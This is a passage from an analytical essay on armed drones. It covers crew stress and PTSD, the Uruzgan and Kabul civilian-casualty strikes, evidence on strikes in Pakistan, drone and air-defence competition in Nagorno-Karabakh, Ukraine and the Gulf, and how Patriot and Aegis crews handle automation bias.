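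The number of posts grew partly because a policy approved in 2017 would give each unit periods away from combat to train and rest, which requires more crews for the same number of patrols. The Air Force planned to have the policy fully in place in 2024. Until then, units had to fit their training around continuous combat missions.

### Exhaustion, distress and post-traumatic symptoms

Surveys by Wayne Chappelle, a psychologist at the US Air Force School of Aerospace Medicine, suggest that drone crews suffer less than soldiers in combat, although press reports often describe the two as alike. For *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators*, Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 people and found that 4.3%, about 47 of them, reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). They compared this with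 rates of 10–18% in other military personnel.

General distress was more common. Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues (2014), in *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, repeated a 2010 survey of Predator and Reaper crews, using a standard distress questionnaire and a separate measure of PTSD symptoms. In surveys of US Air Force drone operators, 10.7% reported high distress.

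A later survey, *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019), found a higher rate of PTSD symptoms, 6.15%, according to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2019). The higher rate doesn't show that the crews' health had got worse, because all 715 people surveyed had watched at least one traumatic event as it happened, and the survey used a newer definition of the disorder.

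#### Shift work

Shift work and long hours seem to explain much of the exhaustion. More than half of the respondents in the Air Force surveys said shift work caused them a moderate to large amount of stress, and long hours were among the top five causes. British drone pilots also rank shift work among their greatest sources of stress.

In GAO's 2020 review, participants in 12 of 14 focus groups said it was hard to get enough sleep, though the groups can't be taken as representative of the whole force. One participant described a squadron's own survey in which people on nights slept three or four hours and then flew combat for eight to twelve hours. Crews changed shifts every five to eight weeks. A health team at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada said three or four months on one shift would be better, because the body clock needs time to adjust. People on the midnight shift also had to choose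 at weekends between keeping their sleep pattern and seeing their families.

Living at home made some of this harder. Pilots in some of GAO's earlier focus groups would have preferred six months overseas, with a clear end, to three or more years of going home each night after fighting a war. Air Force researchers told GAO that adding staff would reduce stress the most, but the headquarters officials responsible for personnel and operations did not know about the researchers' studies until GAO asked about them.

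#### Watching and killing

Drone crews also bear the strain of watching and killing people, which better shifts would not remove. A fighter pilot usually drops a bomb and leaves, but one participant told GAO that drone crews are over a target for 20 hours and then examine the damage, "including seeing body parts". In 13 of the 14 groups, participants said that seeing or causing violence harmed them psychologically. In ten groups, participants said that they or others had not understood at first that the job involved killing.

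In the 2019 survey, people were more likely to have PTSD symptoms if they had witnessed more events in which bystanders died, or if they felt they shared responsibility for such a death. People who worked 51 or more hours a week were also more likely to have symptoms. They probably see more strikes too, so a single survey can't fully separate the two causes. Only about 44 people met the criteria, so it would be easy to read too much into any one of these findings.

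More recent research adds detail but no new rate for American crews. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a review, argues that drone operators' symptoms involve guilt and brooding over past decisions more than fear of being attacked, which fits the finding about bystanders. *Occupational health, risk factors, and protection among unmanned aerial vehicle operator*, a study of Chinese operators at high altitude, found insomnia in 40.3% and memory problems in 45.2%. Altitude itself disturbs sleep, so those figures are weak evidence about crews in Nevada.

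#### Comparison with other crews

Researchers have found similar or lower rates of mental disorder among drone operators, depending on the comparison group, and some results are mixed. In one Air Force survey, intelligence staff who watched live combat video were more distressed than others in their units but had about the same rate of PTSD symptoms (2.5% versus 2%). Tennies (2019), an article in an Air Force journal, reports that almost a quarter of the analysts supporting remote operations suffer from mental health injuries, a much broader category than PTSD.

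All these figures may be somewhat low, because crews have reasons to hide their problems. Health officials at one base told GAO that crews often misreport how much they have rested. Crew members agreed, saying they did not want to be taken off flying and leave the work to their colleagues.

### Uruzgan, February 2010

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, US special forces flew by helicopter to the area of Khod, a village in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province. A Predator crew in Nevada watched three vehicles carrying about 30 civilians on a road there and concluded that the passengers were insurgents on their way to attack the soldiers. Helicopters then fired on the convoy and killed up to 23 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). The drone did not fire, though people often call the attack a drone strike.

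Major General Timothy McHale, who led the military's inquiry, found that the commander on the ground had let the situation develop for several hours. The Predator made this wait possible because it could keep watching. A gunship supporting the soldiers warned at 05:31 that it had fuel for only five more minutes.

The extra hours did not help because the commander never got a good account of what the video showed. According to findings published by DVIDS, a US military news service, he did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles, where they were or which way they were going. He relied on inaccurate reports from the crew and on command posts in Afghanistan that failed to analyse the evidence. McHale found that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force.

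An early idea of this kind is hard to change with video alone. CTV News reported that commanders thought the convoy was heading for the village to reinforce the militants, while Stars and Stripes described a force trying to get round the soldiers' flank. Viewers who already believe a convoy is hostile can interpret almost any route it takes as hostile, whether it drives towards the soldiers or around them.

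The separation between the teams made this worse. The crew had the pictures, the commander had the authority, and the command posts were supposed to weigh one against the other, so each could assume that somebody else had established who was in the vehicles. A report that leaves out its sender's doubts also sounds more certain than the sender was, and the commander could not tell from the words alone how ambiguous the picture was.

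The senior commander in Afghanistan, General Stanley McChrystal, punished six officers and ordered a review of training. McHale found the command posts at fault as well as the Predator crew. *US Air Force Statement on Civilian Casualty Incident* (2010) notes discrepancies in communication, experience and decision-making both on the ground and in the air.

### Kabul, August 2021

Eleven years later, during the evacuation of Kabul, US forces expected another attack on the airport. Intelligence suggested that it might involve a white Toyota Corolla. On 29 August a strike team based in Qatar followed one around the city for about eight hours before a Reaper fired a Hellfire missile at it. The strike killed the driver, an aid worker named Zamarai Ahmadi, and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

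Analysts had seen him load a package into the boot. They judged it to be explosives because of its size and his careful handling, according to documents quoted in Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike*. Schmitt (2021) reported in *Pentagon acknowledges Aug 29 drone strike in Afghanistan was a tragic mistake* that it was most likely water bottles. His care was weak evidence of explosives, because people also handle water bottles carefully when there are a lot of them.

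Eight hours of video can make an innocent driver look more suspicious. Suppose that in any hour an ordinary driver has a 10% chance of doing something that looks suspicious, and a bomber has a 50% chance (both figures are invented). In a single hour, the bomber is five times as likely to do something suspicious. Over eight hours, the ordinary driver has a 57% chance of doing so at least once and the bomber is almost certain to, so the bomber is only about 1.75 times as likely. If one white Corolla in 1,000 carried a bomb, seeing at least one suspicious act in eight hours would raise the chance that a particular Corolla carried one to only about 1 in 570.

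The video can still be useful, but only if analysts also count the hours in which the driver did nothing suspicious. A team that looks mainly for signs of a bomb will find more of them the longer it watches. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reported that Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who reviewed the strike, blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias means reading new evidence to fit what one already believes.

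The team also missed a child it was not looking for, who was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, according to CBS News. Some allowance for hindsight is fair, since Said had weeks to study the footage, while the strike team had hours and believed that an attack was imminent.

The belief persisted after the strike. Central Command announced that a second explosion after the missile hit indicated "a substantial amount of explosive material" in the car. That explosion probably came from a propane or gas tank. The command also said that day that it had no indication of civilian casualties, but six of nine witnesses later told investigators they had learned almost immediately that civilians might have died, according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*.

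Said found no crime and no violation of the laws of war. He described the failure as an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people, and warned against drawing conclusions about other strikes from such an unusual one. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* doubts that the errors were so unusual, and the Uruzgan strike gives some reason to agree. There, too, people watched for hours, settled early on a hostile explanation and failed to pass on the evidence against it. Like the air-defence accidents, these two strikes can't show how common such errors are, but Uruzgan shows that they can occur without the time pressure of Kabul.

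People made the judgements in both cases. The findings do not describe software recommending either target, so automation bias is the wrong explanation. The drones' sensors worked as intended, and more accurate flight software would have made no difference.

### The dispute over strikes in Pakistan

The political damage from drones was most disputed in Pakistan, where the CIA ran a separate, covert programme. In May 2009 Kilcullen and Exum (2009), in *Death From Above, Outrage Down Below*, called for an end to the strikes. David Kilcullen had advised General David Petraeus on counterinsurgency, and Andrew Exum had served in Iraq and Afghanistan as an Army Ranger. They accepted that the strikes had benefits but thought the harm was greater. Their first reason, quoted in The Immanent Frame's *Drones in Pakistan* (2009), was that the strikes had created a "siege mentality" among Pakistani civilians.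 They compared this with Somalia in 2005 and 2006, where similar strikes killed individual militants but public anger strengthened the extremists.

Fair (2010), in *Drones Over Pakistan*, objected that Kilcullen and Exum had used casualty figures that Pakistani analysts regarded as fabricated, and that people confused the CIA's strikes with the military's deadlier ones in Afghanistan. Long War Journal (2009) describes an exchange in which Exum replied that careless readers had wrongly assumed he and Kilcullen accepted the Pakistani reports. If the figures were too high, the moral case against the strikes is weakened more than the political one, because people who believe that drones are killing many civilians may turn against the government responsible even if the true number is small.

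Using data from 2007 to 2011, Johnston and Sarbahi found in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (2016) that strikes were associated with fewer and less deadly militant attacks, and with fewer killings of tribal elders. This is good evidence against the idea that each strike promptly provokes more attacks than it prevents. But they found no long-term effect, and their data could not show whether the strikes helped militants to recruit. In a passage quoted by The American Prospect, they call any reduction in violence "modest in scope".

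The strikes may have worked partly by frightening the militants who survived. *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* finds that violence fell by more than the damage from the strikes could explain. Militants who feared the drones moved and communicated less, and trusted one another less. This would also help explain why the strikes had no long-term effect, since militants could go back to their old habits once the drones had gone.

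Mahmood and Jetter (2019) reached the opposite conclusion, that strikes encouraged terrorism, from 420 strikes between 2006 and 2016. Comparing strikes with later attacks can mislead, because the CIA may strike more when militants are already active. They therefore used the wind, which can affect drone flights but should have little to do with militants' plans. The method depends on wind having no other effect on attacks. If wind also kept militants at home, calm weather would bring both more strikes and more attacks, and the strikes would wrongly look like the cause. Another study compared strikes that killed militant leaders with strikes that missed them, and found more attacks after the hits in three of the following six months. Its preferred explanation was that new leaders struggled to control their men, rather than public anger.

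The evidence leans against Kilcullen and Exum on recruitment. Butt (2019), in a review of Aqil Shah's work, reports that Shah found no evidence of a significant effect in his interviews in Pakistan. Interviews may miss recruits who have good reason not to talk, but they address the question more directly than counts of attacks do.

Johnston and Sarbahi's finding therefore supports the tactical benefit that Kilcullen and Exum had already conceded, but leaves most of their strategic argument untested. Attacks in a district could fall even as its people became more hostile to the United States or to their own government. To test for this change, researchers would need to have tracked opinion and political loyalties in the same places before and after the strikes, and in areas where the drones did not fly.

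## Drone advantage and its costs from Nagorno-Karabakh to Ukraine and the Gulf

Predators and Reapers could circle over Afghanistan for hours because the enemy had few weapons that could reach them. Against armies with proper air defences, drones' advantage has been harder to keep. A new kind of drone does great damage at first, but once the enemy learns to counter it, the same result takes more drones, more people and better software.

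### The Bayraktar TB2

The Bayraktar TB2 is a Turkish armed drone that, like the Predator, flies at medium altitude for many hours. Azerbaijan used it and Israeli loitering munitions in its 44-day war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, which began on 27 September 2020. Early in the war Azerbaijan's drones destroyed around 60 Armenian air-defence systems. Armenia lost about a third of its tanks and shot down only two TB2s. Many commentators concluded that drones had decided the war.

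Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) point out in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* that air defences shot down some of the same types of drone in Libya and Syria, so the drone alone can't explain what happened in Nagorno-Karabakh. Most of Armenia's missile batteries dated from the 1960s and 1970s, and some could not track small targets. Others detected the TB2 drones but could not reach their altitude, and poor links between systems kept them from passing the target to a battery that could.

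Azerbaijan also flew old light aircraft by remote control as bait. Armenian crews gave away their positions when they switched on their radars to track the aircraft. The radars had detected real aircraft, but the crews mistook them for the main attack.

Armenia adapted by bringing in newer Russian missiles and jamming equipment that broke the radio links between some drones and their crews. Azerbaijan's advantage shrank, but the new systems were too few and came too late to change the outcome. Weather could also stop the drones. When about 400 Azerbaijani special forces attacked the city of Shusha, fog kept the drones out of the battle, and the attackers fought at close range in the streets.

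#### Ukraine in early 2022

Ukraine's TB2s did well against Russian columns in the first days of the invasion, partly because Russian air-defence crews had orders to presume that aircraft were friendly. Russian commanders gave these orders on the assumption that their opening missile strikes had worked, Zabrodskyi explains in *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting*, a 2022 study for RUSI. Ukrainian aircraft and TB2s could then attack even formations that had air defence with them. The orders encouraged the opposite mistake to that of the Patriot crew in 2003, which took a friendly Tornado for a threat and shot it down. Some Russian crews apparently never switched their systems on, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Russia's War in Ukraine*.

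The Russians corrected this within weeks. By about the tenth day they were deploying jamming equipment systematically, and their missile coverage was becoming denser. Zabrodskyi writes that strike drones became impossible to use over much of the battlefield. RUSI's *The Russian Air War and Ukrainian Requirements for Air Defence* describes Russian ground-based air defence as highly effective from March onwards, especially long-range missiles paired with an all-altitude radar. CNAS, a Washington defence think tank, reports in *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) that Russian missiles shot down most of Ukraine's TB2s. Ukraine last made major use of them in the fight for Snake Island in May and June 2022.

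Organisation made the difference because shooting down a drone takes several steps. A radar has to detect it, someone has to identify it as hostile, and a launcher within range has to receive the track and fire in time. If any step fails, the drone survives, so a TB2 could fly safely past a battery that was switched off or whose crew presumed the drone was friendly. When every step works, the TB2 has little protection. In *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology* (2022), Calcara and three of his co-authors estimate that Russian early-warning radars can detect a drone of this kind up to 126 miles away.

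Higher losses raise the cost of each flight. If a drone has a chance *L* of being shot down on each flight, it lasts 1/*L* flights on average. Suppose a drone costs $5 million, and take two invented loss rates, 2% and 30%. At 2%, the drone lasts 50 flights on average, at $100,000 each. At 30%, it lasts just over three, at $1.5 million each. An army may therefore stop sending its drones long before it runs out of them.

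The number of TB2s Russia shot down is uncertain. By late May 2022, photographs confirmed only eight losses, while Moscow claimed more than Ukraine had ever owned. The photographic count is a minimum, because some wrecks are never photographed. Videos of TB2 strikes also became rarer, which could reflect losses, a shortage of missiles or secrecy about operations. Jamestown Foundation's *A Dangerous Drone for All Seasons* argued in 2022 that the TB2 had destroyed far more than it had cost. That may be true of the whole campaign, but it doesn't show that the drone could continue to do so. A Ukrainian pilot quoted by Calcara and his co-authors said that TB2s had become "almost useless" against Russia's improved defences.

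### FPV drones

Smaller drones were also vulnerable. In the fighting for the Donbas in mid-2022, Ukrainian quadcopters lasted about three flights on average and military drones about six, according to CNAS. An army that expects to lose a drone after three flights has good reason to buy cheap ones, and may even accept drones that fly only once.

The pilot of an FPV (first-person-view) drone steers it through its onboard camera, usually wearing goggles, and the drone explodes on impact. Ukrainian volunteers adapted the first ones from racing drones. By June 2023 Russian forces were regularly using them too, so Ukraine had the advantage to itself for only a few months.

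#### How much of the damage drones cause

The published estimates of drones' share of the damage are all high, but they count different things.

| Date | Source of the figure | What it counts | Drones' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | RUSI fieldwork | Russian systems damaged or destroyed | 60–70% |
| January 2026 | Latvian intelligence | Casualties on both sides | 70–80% |
| January 2026 | President Zelensky | Russian targets destroyed | Over 80% |
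| September 2026 | Ukrainian official counts | Russian soldiers killed or badly wounded | About 71% |
| September 2026 | Former defence minister Fedorov | Strikes on the battlefield | Over 95% |

The first figure comes from RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, which covers the fighting in 2024. Dagens' *Report states that one kind of weapon is responsible* gives the Latvian estimate, and hirado.hu's *Ukrajnai háború* (2026) gives Zelensky's. The September casualty figures are in Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026), and Fedorov's claim is in Thomas (2026), *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*.

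The 95% figure in the table is a share of strikes, including those that miss, so drones' share of casualties could be smaller. The table therefore doesn't show a steady rise from 60% to 95%. All five figures cover several kinds of drone, including ones that drop bombs and return, so they overstate what FPVs do alone.

The September count is the most precise, at 32,739 casualties from drones out of 46,230. Ukraine's defence ministry says that each drone casualty is recorded on video and that a government body, Brave1, checks the videos. But units earn points for confirmed hits, which they can exchange for more drones and equipment, so they have a reason to claim as many as possible. Judging from a video whether a man is badly wounded also leaves some room to overcount. The Latvian estimate comes from outside Ukraine's army and is in the same range, which makes the official figure more believable.

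#### Drones per hit

RUSI found in its fieldwork that 60% to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their target, depending on the part of the front and the pilot's skill. The official counts for 2026 record hits but not misses, so they can't show whether this rate has improved.

Let *p* be the chance that one drone reaches its target. A crew uses one drone, and with chance 1 − *p* it has to start again, so the average number of drones it uses to reach a target, *N*, satisfies *N* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*N*. This gives *N* = 1/*p*.

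| Chance of reaching the target | Drones per hit, on average | Chance that five in a row all fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10 | 59% |
| 20% | 5 | 33% |
| 40% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 75% | 1.3 | 0.1% |

RUSI's range corresponds to the second and third rows. The first row is close to what long-range drones face when they attack well-defended sites inside Russia. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, citing another RUSI study, reports that about one in ten gets through.

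RUSI found that most FPV drones that hit armoured vehicles did not destroy them. If 40% of hits destroyed the vehicle (an invented figure), a crew with a 20% chance of hitting would need 12.5 drones on average for each vehicle it destroyed.

Results can also vary widely around the average from shift to shift. Suppose jamming stops every drone on half of a crew's shifts, and 40% get through on the others. The overall rate is 20%, but the crew could send 20 drones on a jammed shift and hit nothing.

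Zelensky said Ukrainian drones hit 819,737 Russian targets in 2025. If FPVs had made all of these hits at a success rate of 20% to 40%, that would have taken two to four million drones, or roughly 5,600 to 11,200 flights a day. The true number was probably lower because reusable drones made some of the hits, but each flight still required someone to prepare and fly the drone.

#### More drones for a similar effect

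Ukraine appears to be buying more drones for each Russian casualty they cause. Mediafax's *Bilanțul Kievului după atacurile cu drone din 2026* (2026) reports that the defence ministry's purchasing agency contracted four times as many drones in 2026 as in 2025. Russian casualties from drones have not grown nearly as much. Zelensky put the number of Russians killed and badly wounded in December 2025 at 35,000. If drones caused 70–80% of these, the September 2026 figure for drone casualties was at most a third higher. The monthly figure ranged from about 26,000 to 34,000 during 2026, with no clear upward trend.

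This comparison is rough because a contract signed in 2026 may lead to deliveries in 2027, and the purchases include drones for other jobs. But a weaker return would make sense if Russian soldiers have become harder to find and hit. In Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), a Ukrainian tank commander keeps his T-72 hidden under netting because armour won't enter an open field. A Ukrainian military spokesman says Russia too has largely stopped using tanks in assaults, because drones can find and hit vehicles up to 20 kilometres from the front.

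The lead has also changed hands more than once. Dagens cites an Atlantic Council assessment that the balance had moved towards Russia since late 2024. In August 2025, Stepanenko (2025), in *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction*, credited Russian drones with hitting targets behind the Ukrainian front, helping Russian troops advance on key towns. By May 2026, her colleagues at the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, described Ukraine as having "tactical drone superiority", though one of them told Forbes that its lead in technology was marginal.

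### The strain on drone crews in Ukraine

Predator crews fought from another continent and drove home after a shift. An FPV crew usually works within a few kilometres of the enemy, in the zone where enemy drones search for targets. Crews must cross that zone to reach and leave their positions, so they commonly stay for days and take turns working. If each flight takes half an hour, including preparation, a crew can fly 24 drones in twelve hours. At RUSI's rates, five to ten of those would hit something and the rest would fail.

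CNAS notes that FPV drones take more skill to fly than ordinary quadcopters, and RUSI found that success depends partly on the pilot. A tired or newly trained pilot therefore needs more drones for each hit, and the extra flights add to fatigue. This limits how far an army can make up for a lower success rate by launching more drones. Experienced pilots also take longer to replace than drones, even though Ukraine's "army of drones" programme trained 10,000 pilots in its first seven months.

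The enemy also targets the pilots. A good crew is harder to replace than a drone, so killing the crew does more lasting damage. Units of Russia's Rubicon Centre, a specialised drone organisation, "actively target Ukrainian drone operators" and jamming equipment, according to a RUSI study quoted by Forces News. A crew has to divide its attention between its drone's video and the sky above its shelter. In the simulator experiments on monitoring, people with several tasks missed failures that they caught easily when they had only one task.

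#### Jamming and identification

Crews also lose drones to their own side. CNAS reports that Russian jamming in 2022 worked well against Ukrainian drones but also brought down many Russian ones, because the jamming units did little to coordinate with Russian drone crews. A jammer blocks a band of radio frequencies for everyone. Infantry who hear a drone overhead want the jammer on immediately, but turning it on may cut the video of a friendly crew two kilometres away. The crew sees the same blank screen whether the cause is enemy jamming, friendly jamming or a loose wire, so it may draw the wrong conclusion about the drone or the enemy.

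Soldiers on the ground also struggle to tell friendly drones from enemy ones. Both armies fly the same commercial models, and small drones don't normally carry IFF equipment. A soldier who shoots at every quadcopter will destroy some of his own army's, but he may die if he waits to be sure. Crewed aircraft had this problem earlier in the war. Zabrodskyi describes how Ukraine first had its fighters and air defences operate at different times, but could not reliably tell infantry with shoulder-fired missiles which period was in effect. Ukraine then gave the fighters and air defences separate areas, which is harder to do with thousands of small drones over the same trenches.

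#### Watching the deaths

An FPV pilot usually watches the target until the moment of impact, and another drone often films what follows. Ukraine's count for September was 32,739 casualties, about 1,090 a day, all of them on video. Under the points system, a crew's future supplies depend partly on those videos. In American surveys, about 4% to 6% of drone operators reported symptoms of PTSD, but the surveys are a poor guide for Ukraine's crews because the American operators were not under fire. Fighting for their own country might make killing easier for Ukrainian crews to live with than it was for crews in Nevada, but it might also make them less able to stop.

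### Terminal guidance

Many FPVs fail on the last stretch, where the drone flies low, hills or trees block its radio signal, and jammers protect the target. Terminal guidance software takes over at this point. The pilot flies the drone to the area and picks a target on the screen, and the software then tracks the target in the camera image and steers towards it, even if the radio link fails.

Terminal guidance software takes over the steering, but the operator still has to find the target, identify it, and judge whether it is worth attacking and whether civilians or friendly troops are near. Mistakes in these judgments become harder to correct. A pilot who steers by hand until impact can turn away if a civilian car appears or the "enemy" waves a familiar flag, but a pilot using terminal guidance can't do so once the link is lost. This is still control by consent, but the person consents earlier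 and with a worse view.

The software could also start tracking something else, such as a second vehicle that passes in front of the first. A human pilot would probably notice the switch but may have no video by then.

#### Claims of success

Developers and users make strong claims for terminal guidance. In a widely quoted comparison that Kateryna Bondar of CSIS published in 2025, drones with autonomous guidance hit 70–80% of their targets, compared with 10–20% for drones flown by hand. Guidance would reduce the average number of drones needed per hit from between five and ten to fewer than two.

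Such claims depend on which flights are counted. Suppose half of all FPVs fail before they get near a target, through jamming, bad weather or faulty parts, and the software then succeeds with 75% of the rest. A developer could truthfully report 75%, while the crew would see 37.5% of its launches succeed. Terminal guidance can only save drones that would have failed on the last stretch. The comparison also doesn't measure whether the drone hit the right target.

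Stepanenko (2025), in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, was much more cautious. She accepted that AI could reduce the need for human operators and help drones get past jamming, and that both armies were racing to develop it, but she argued that the revolution had not arrived by June 2025. Two months later she attributed important Russian gains from drones to combined tactics and adaptations, which suggests that drones could change a battle without an AI revolution.

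#### What had changed by late 2026

Software has become more important since then. Forbes' *Ukrainian AI Drones Are Tearing Into Russian Logistics* credits AI-equipped drones with damaging Russian supply lines. Can Kasapoglu, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, writes of "AI-augmented battle networks", in which software helps to connect what drones detect with the units that can act on it. Developers also have far more material to train their software on. War Room (2025), a journal of the US Army War College, describes a Ukrainian non-profit organisation that collects video from over 15,000 front-line drone crews. A system trained on combat footage should cope better with mud, smoke and camouflage than one trained on parade-ground footage, although the enemy can still change what its vehicles look like.

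Stepanenko's judgement therefore no longer accurately describes what the two armies use, but it has held up better as a warning against expecting software to replace crews. Ukraine is still buying more drones each year and rewarding units for individual hits, which it would have less reason to do if a few operators could leave the work to machines. George Barros, the ISW analyst who spoke to Forbes, claimed only a marginal advantage for Ukraine in technology and drone innovation, whereas an AI revolution on one side would presumably have produced a larger one.

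### The cost of defence in the Gulf

Cost also constrains defenders. Ukrainian forces often let Russian reconnaissance drones pass because a missile was scarcer and far more expensive than the drone, according to CNAS. The drones then reported the positions of Ukrainian troops behind the front.

In 2026 Iran sent large numbers of attack drones against US bases and Gulf states, whose defences relied heavily on Patriot. Outside estimates usually put the cost of an Iranian Shahed drone at $20,000 to $50,000, while one of the newest Patriot interceptors costs about $4 million, or 80 to 200 times as much. At $35,000 each, 100 drones cost $3.5 million, while stopping them would cost $400 million with one such interceptor per drone, or $800 million if crews fired two at each to be safe.

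This comparison makes the defence look more wasteful than it is, because it leaves out the damage the drone could do. If a drone has a 20% chance of reaching a fuel plant and doing $50 million of damage, stopping it is worth $10 million on average, well above the $4 million price of an interceptor. The number of interceptors is the more serious limit. A country that has 500 and fires one at each of 100 drones a day will run out in five days, and will then have nothing to stop the ballistic missiles that only those interceptors can reach.

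Defenders therefore want to use guns, jamming and cheap interceptor drones against the drones and save the missiles. Ukraine's interceptor drones are usually reported to cost a few thousand dollars. At $5,000 each and with a 50% chance of success, they would cost $10,000 per drone destroyed, less than the Shahed itself. But many need a pilot for at least part of the flight. If each attempt occupies a pilot for ten minutes, destroying 100 drones takes about 200 attempts and 33 hours of flying. All of that flying has to happen during the attack, so the defender needs many more trained people.

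#### Why large attacks favour control by exception

Cheap weapons don't reduce the number of decisions. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers the last 20 kilometres to a base in 400 seconds, so two operators who share the work have 800 seconds between them.

| Drones arriving together | Operator time for each |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 80 seconds |
| 60 | 13 seconds |
| 200 | 4 seconds |

Against ten drones, each operator can look at a track, compare it with a second source and approve a shot. Against 200, approval means pressing a button every four seconds, and the crew would do better to switch to control by exception, in which the system acts unless they intervene. A crew under attack has good reason to switch and may do so without orders. West Point researchers quoted by Ptak, a journalist in Ukraine, warn that control can shift quietly from people to machines when communications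 fail or survival depends on seconds. Yaroslav Honshar, who works with front-line drone units, told Ptak that when a Shahed is heading for a city, the moral question is "how to stop it in time".

The change is easy to defend during an attack. Suppose 60 drones and two friendly fighters are in the air, and the software marks 99% of drones and 5% of friendly aircraft as hostile (invented rates). More than 99% of its hostile marks would then be correct. The crew sees that the software is nearly always right and has no time to check it.

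The danger comes a little later, because the base rate changes. When one drone is left and ten fighters are returning, the software has the same error rates, but about a third of the aircraft it marks as hostile are friendly. The console may look the same at both moments, and a crew that has just fought off a mass attack is tired and expects more drones. The *Gettysburg* fired on returning American jets after months of drone attacks in the Red Sea, though its crew had other problems too.

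A crew could return to control by consent as soon as the attack ends, but it has to know when that is. Drones can arrive in waves, and a pause may last ten minutes or all night. The crew endangers the base if it turns off control by exception too early and friendly aircraft if it waits too long.

### Did drones transform war?

Calcara and colleagues used the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh to test three main claims made by proponents of a drone revolution, and rejected all three. The claims were that drones favour the attacker because they can slip past air defences, that they help weak states against strong ones, and that they make close combat unnecessary. The researchers see air warfare since the 1960s as a competition between hiding and finding, in which drones are one more thing to hide or find. In Syria, for example, Turkey located Syrian soldiers by hacking their phones,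 then struck them with drones and artillery. When the soldiers switched from phones to paper messages, Turkey abruptly lost its advantage.

In Nagorno-Karabakh, drones favoured the stronger side. Azerbaijan spent $2.2 billion on defence in 2020, compared with Armenia's $638 million. It also had Turkish equipment, advisers and skilled operators, but still needed its infantry to take the ground.

The later history of the TB2 in Ukraine supports this argument well, but FPVs are a different test. Calcara and colleagues limited their study to drones of the TB2's class, weighing more than 600 kilograms, and to the technology of the time. In their article on air defence, they did consider cheap, expendable drones, but doubted that these would offer much advantage, because a drone good enough to survive in defended airspace would cost too much to throw away. This objection does not apply to FPVs,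 which cost so little that an army can lose most of them and still use them to cause most of the enemy's casualties.

FPV drones still give little support to the first of the three claims about a drone revolution. Their effect is very large but mostly the opposite of what proponents predicted, because small drones have made it extremely dangerous to attack across open ground. The Latvian intelligence service concluded that drones make the war more dynamic tactically but reduce either side's chance of a strategic breakthrough.

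The evidence on whether drones help weak states against strong ones is mixed. Drones helped Ukraine hold off a much larger army, which is more than Calcara and colleagues' work would suggest. But Russia copied the FPV drone within months and for a time used drones better than Ukraine did. The Latvian report describes Western military and political support as decisive, and Kasapoglu, who believes in a drone revolution, warns that Ukraine's drone revolution depends heavily on Chinese parts. A weak state without rich allies or foreign suppliers might have gained much less from its drones.

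Close combat has changed but has not disappeared. CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* describes an assault near Kharkiv carried out only by machines, which a Ukrainian brigade called the first on record. But Ukraine counted more than 46,000 Russian casualties in one month, which shows that many soldiers still attack on foot or defend trenches. Thomas Greenwood, a retired US Marine colonel, accepts in *What Military Revolution?* that drones have given both sides great tactical advantages, but doubts that technology alone makes a military revolution.

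Calcara and colleagues also suggested that modern war would become harder and more expensive to wage, and the fighting in Ukraine and the Gulf supports this. The TB2 largely lost its advantage when flying over defended territory. FPVs have kept theirs, but doing so takes more and more drones, pilots and software. Drones have transformed how soldiers move, hide and die, even if they have not given either army an easier way to win.

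How long the drone advantage lasts depends partly on defence. If someone fields cheap, reliable protection against FPV drones and tanks return to open fields, the past few years will look like another round in the competition between hiding and finding. If armoured vehicles are still under netting a decade from now, it will be much harder to argue that drones did not transform war.

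## What reduces over-trust and misreading

Armed forces can try to prevent these failures with training, better displays, harder tests and rules about human approval. Nearly every remedy takes time or attention, which a crew facing 200 drones has little of, so it matters how much people can do before an attack starts.

### How the Army ran Patriot and the Navy ran Aegis

CSET's 2024 study compares two US services that used similar machines in very different ways. Patriot and Aegis crews can both identify each radar track by hand, let the software identify tracks while people decide when to fire, or let the software fire unless somebody stops it.

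| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred way of fighting | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Doctrine favours decisions by the crew |
| Identifying a track | Crews learned to trust the software's label | Several qualified sailors take part, and can work by hand even in an automatic mode |
| Training before 2003 | Rote drills | Warnings that equipment, including IFF, may fail |

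To counter automation bias, the Navy has several people look at a track before anyone fires, so they have a chance to catch a wrong label. This takes more sailors and more time than the Army's approach. Switching Patriot to semi-automatic mode would not alone have fixed the Army's problem, because in some of the 2003 incidents the system was already in that mode and a person confirmed the software's mistake.

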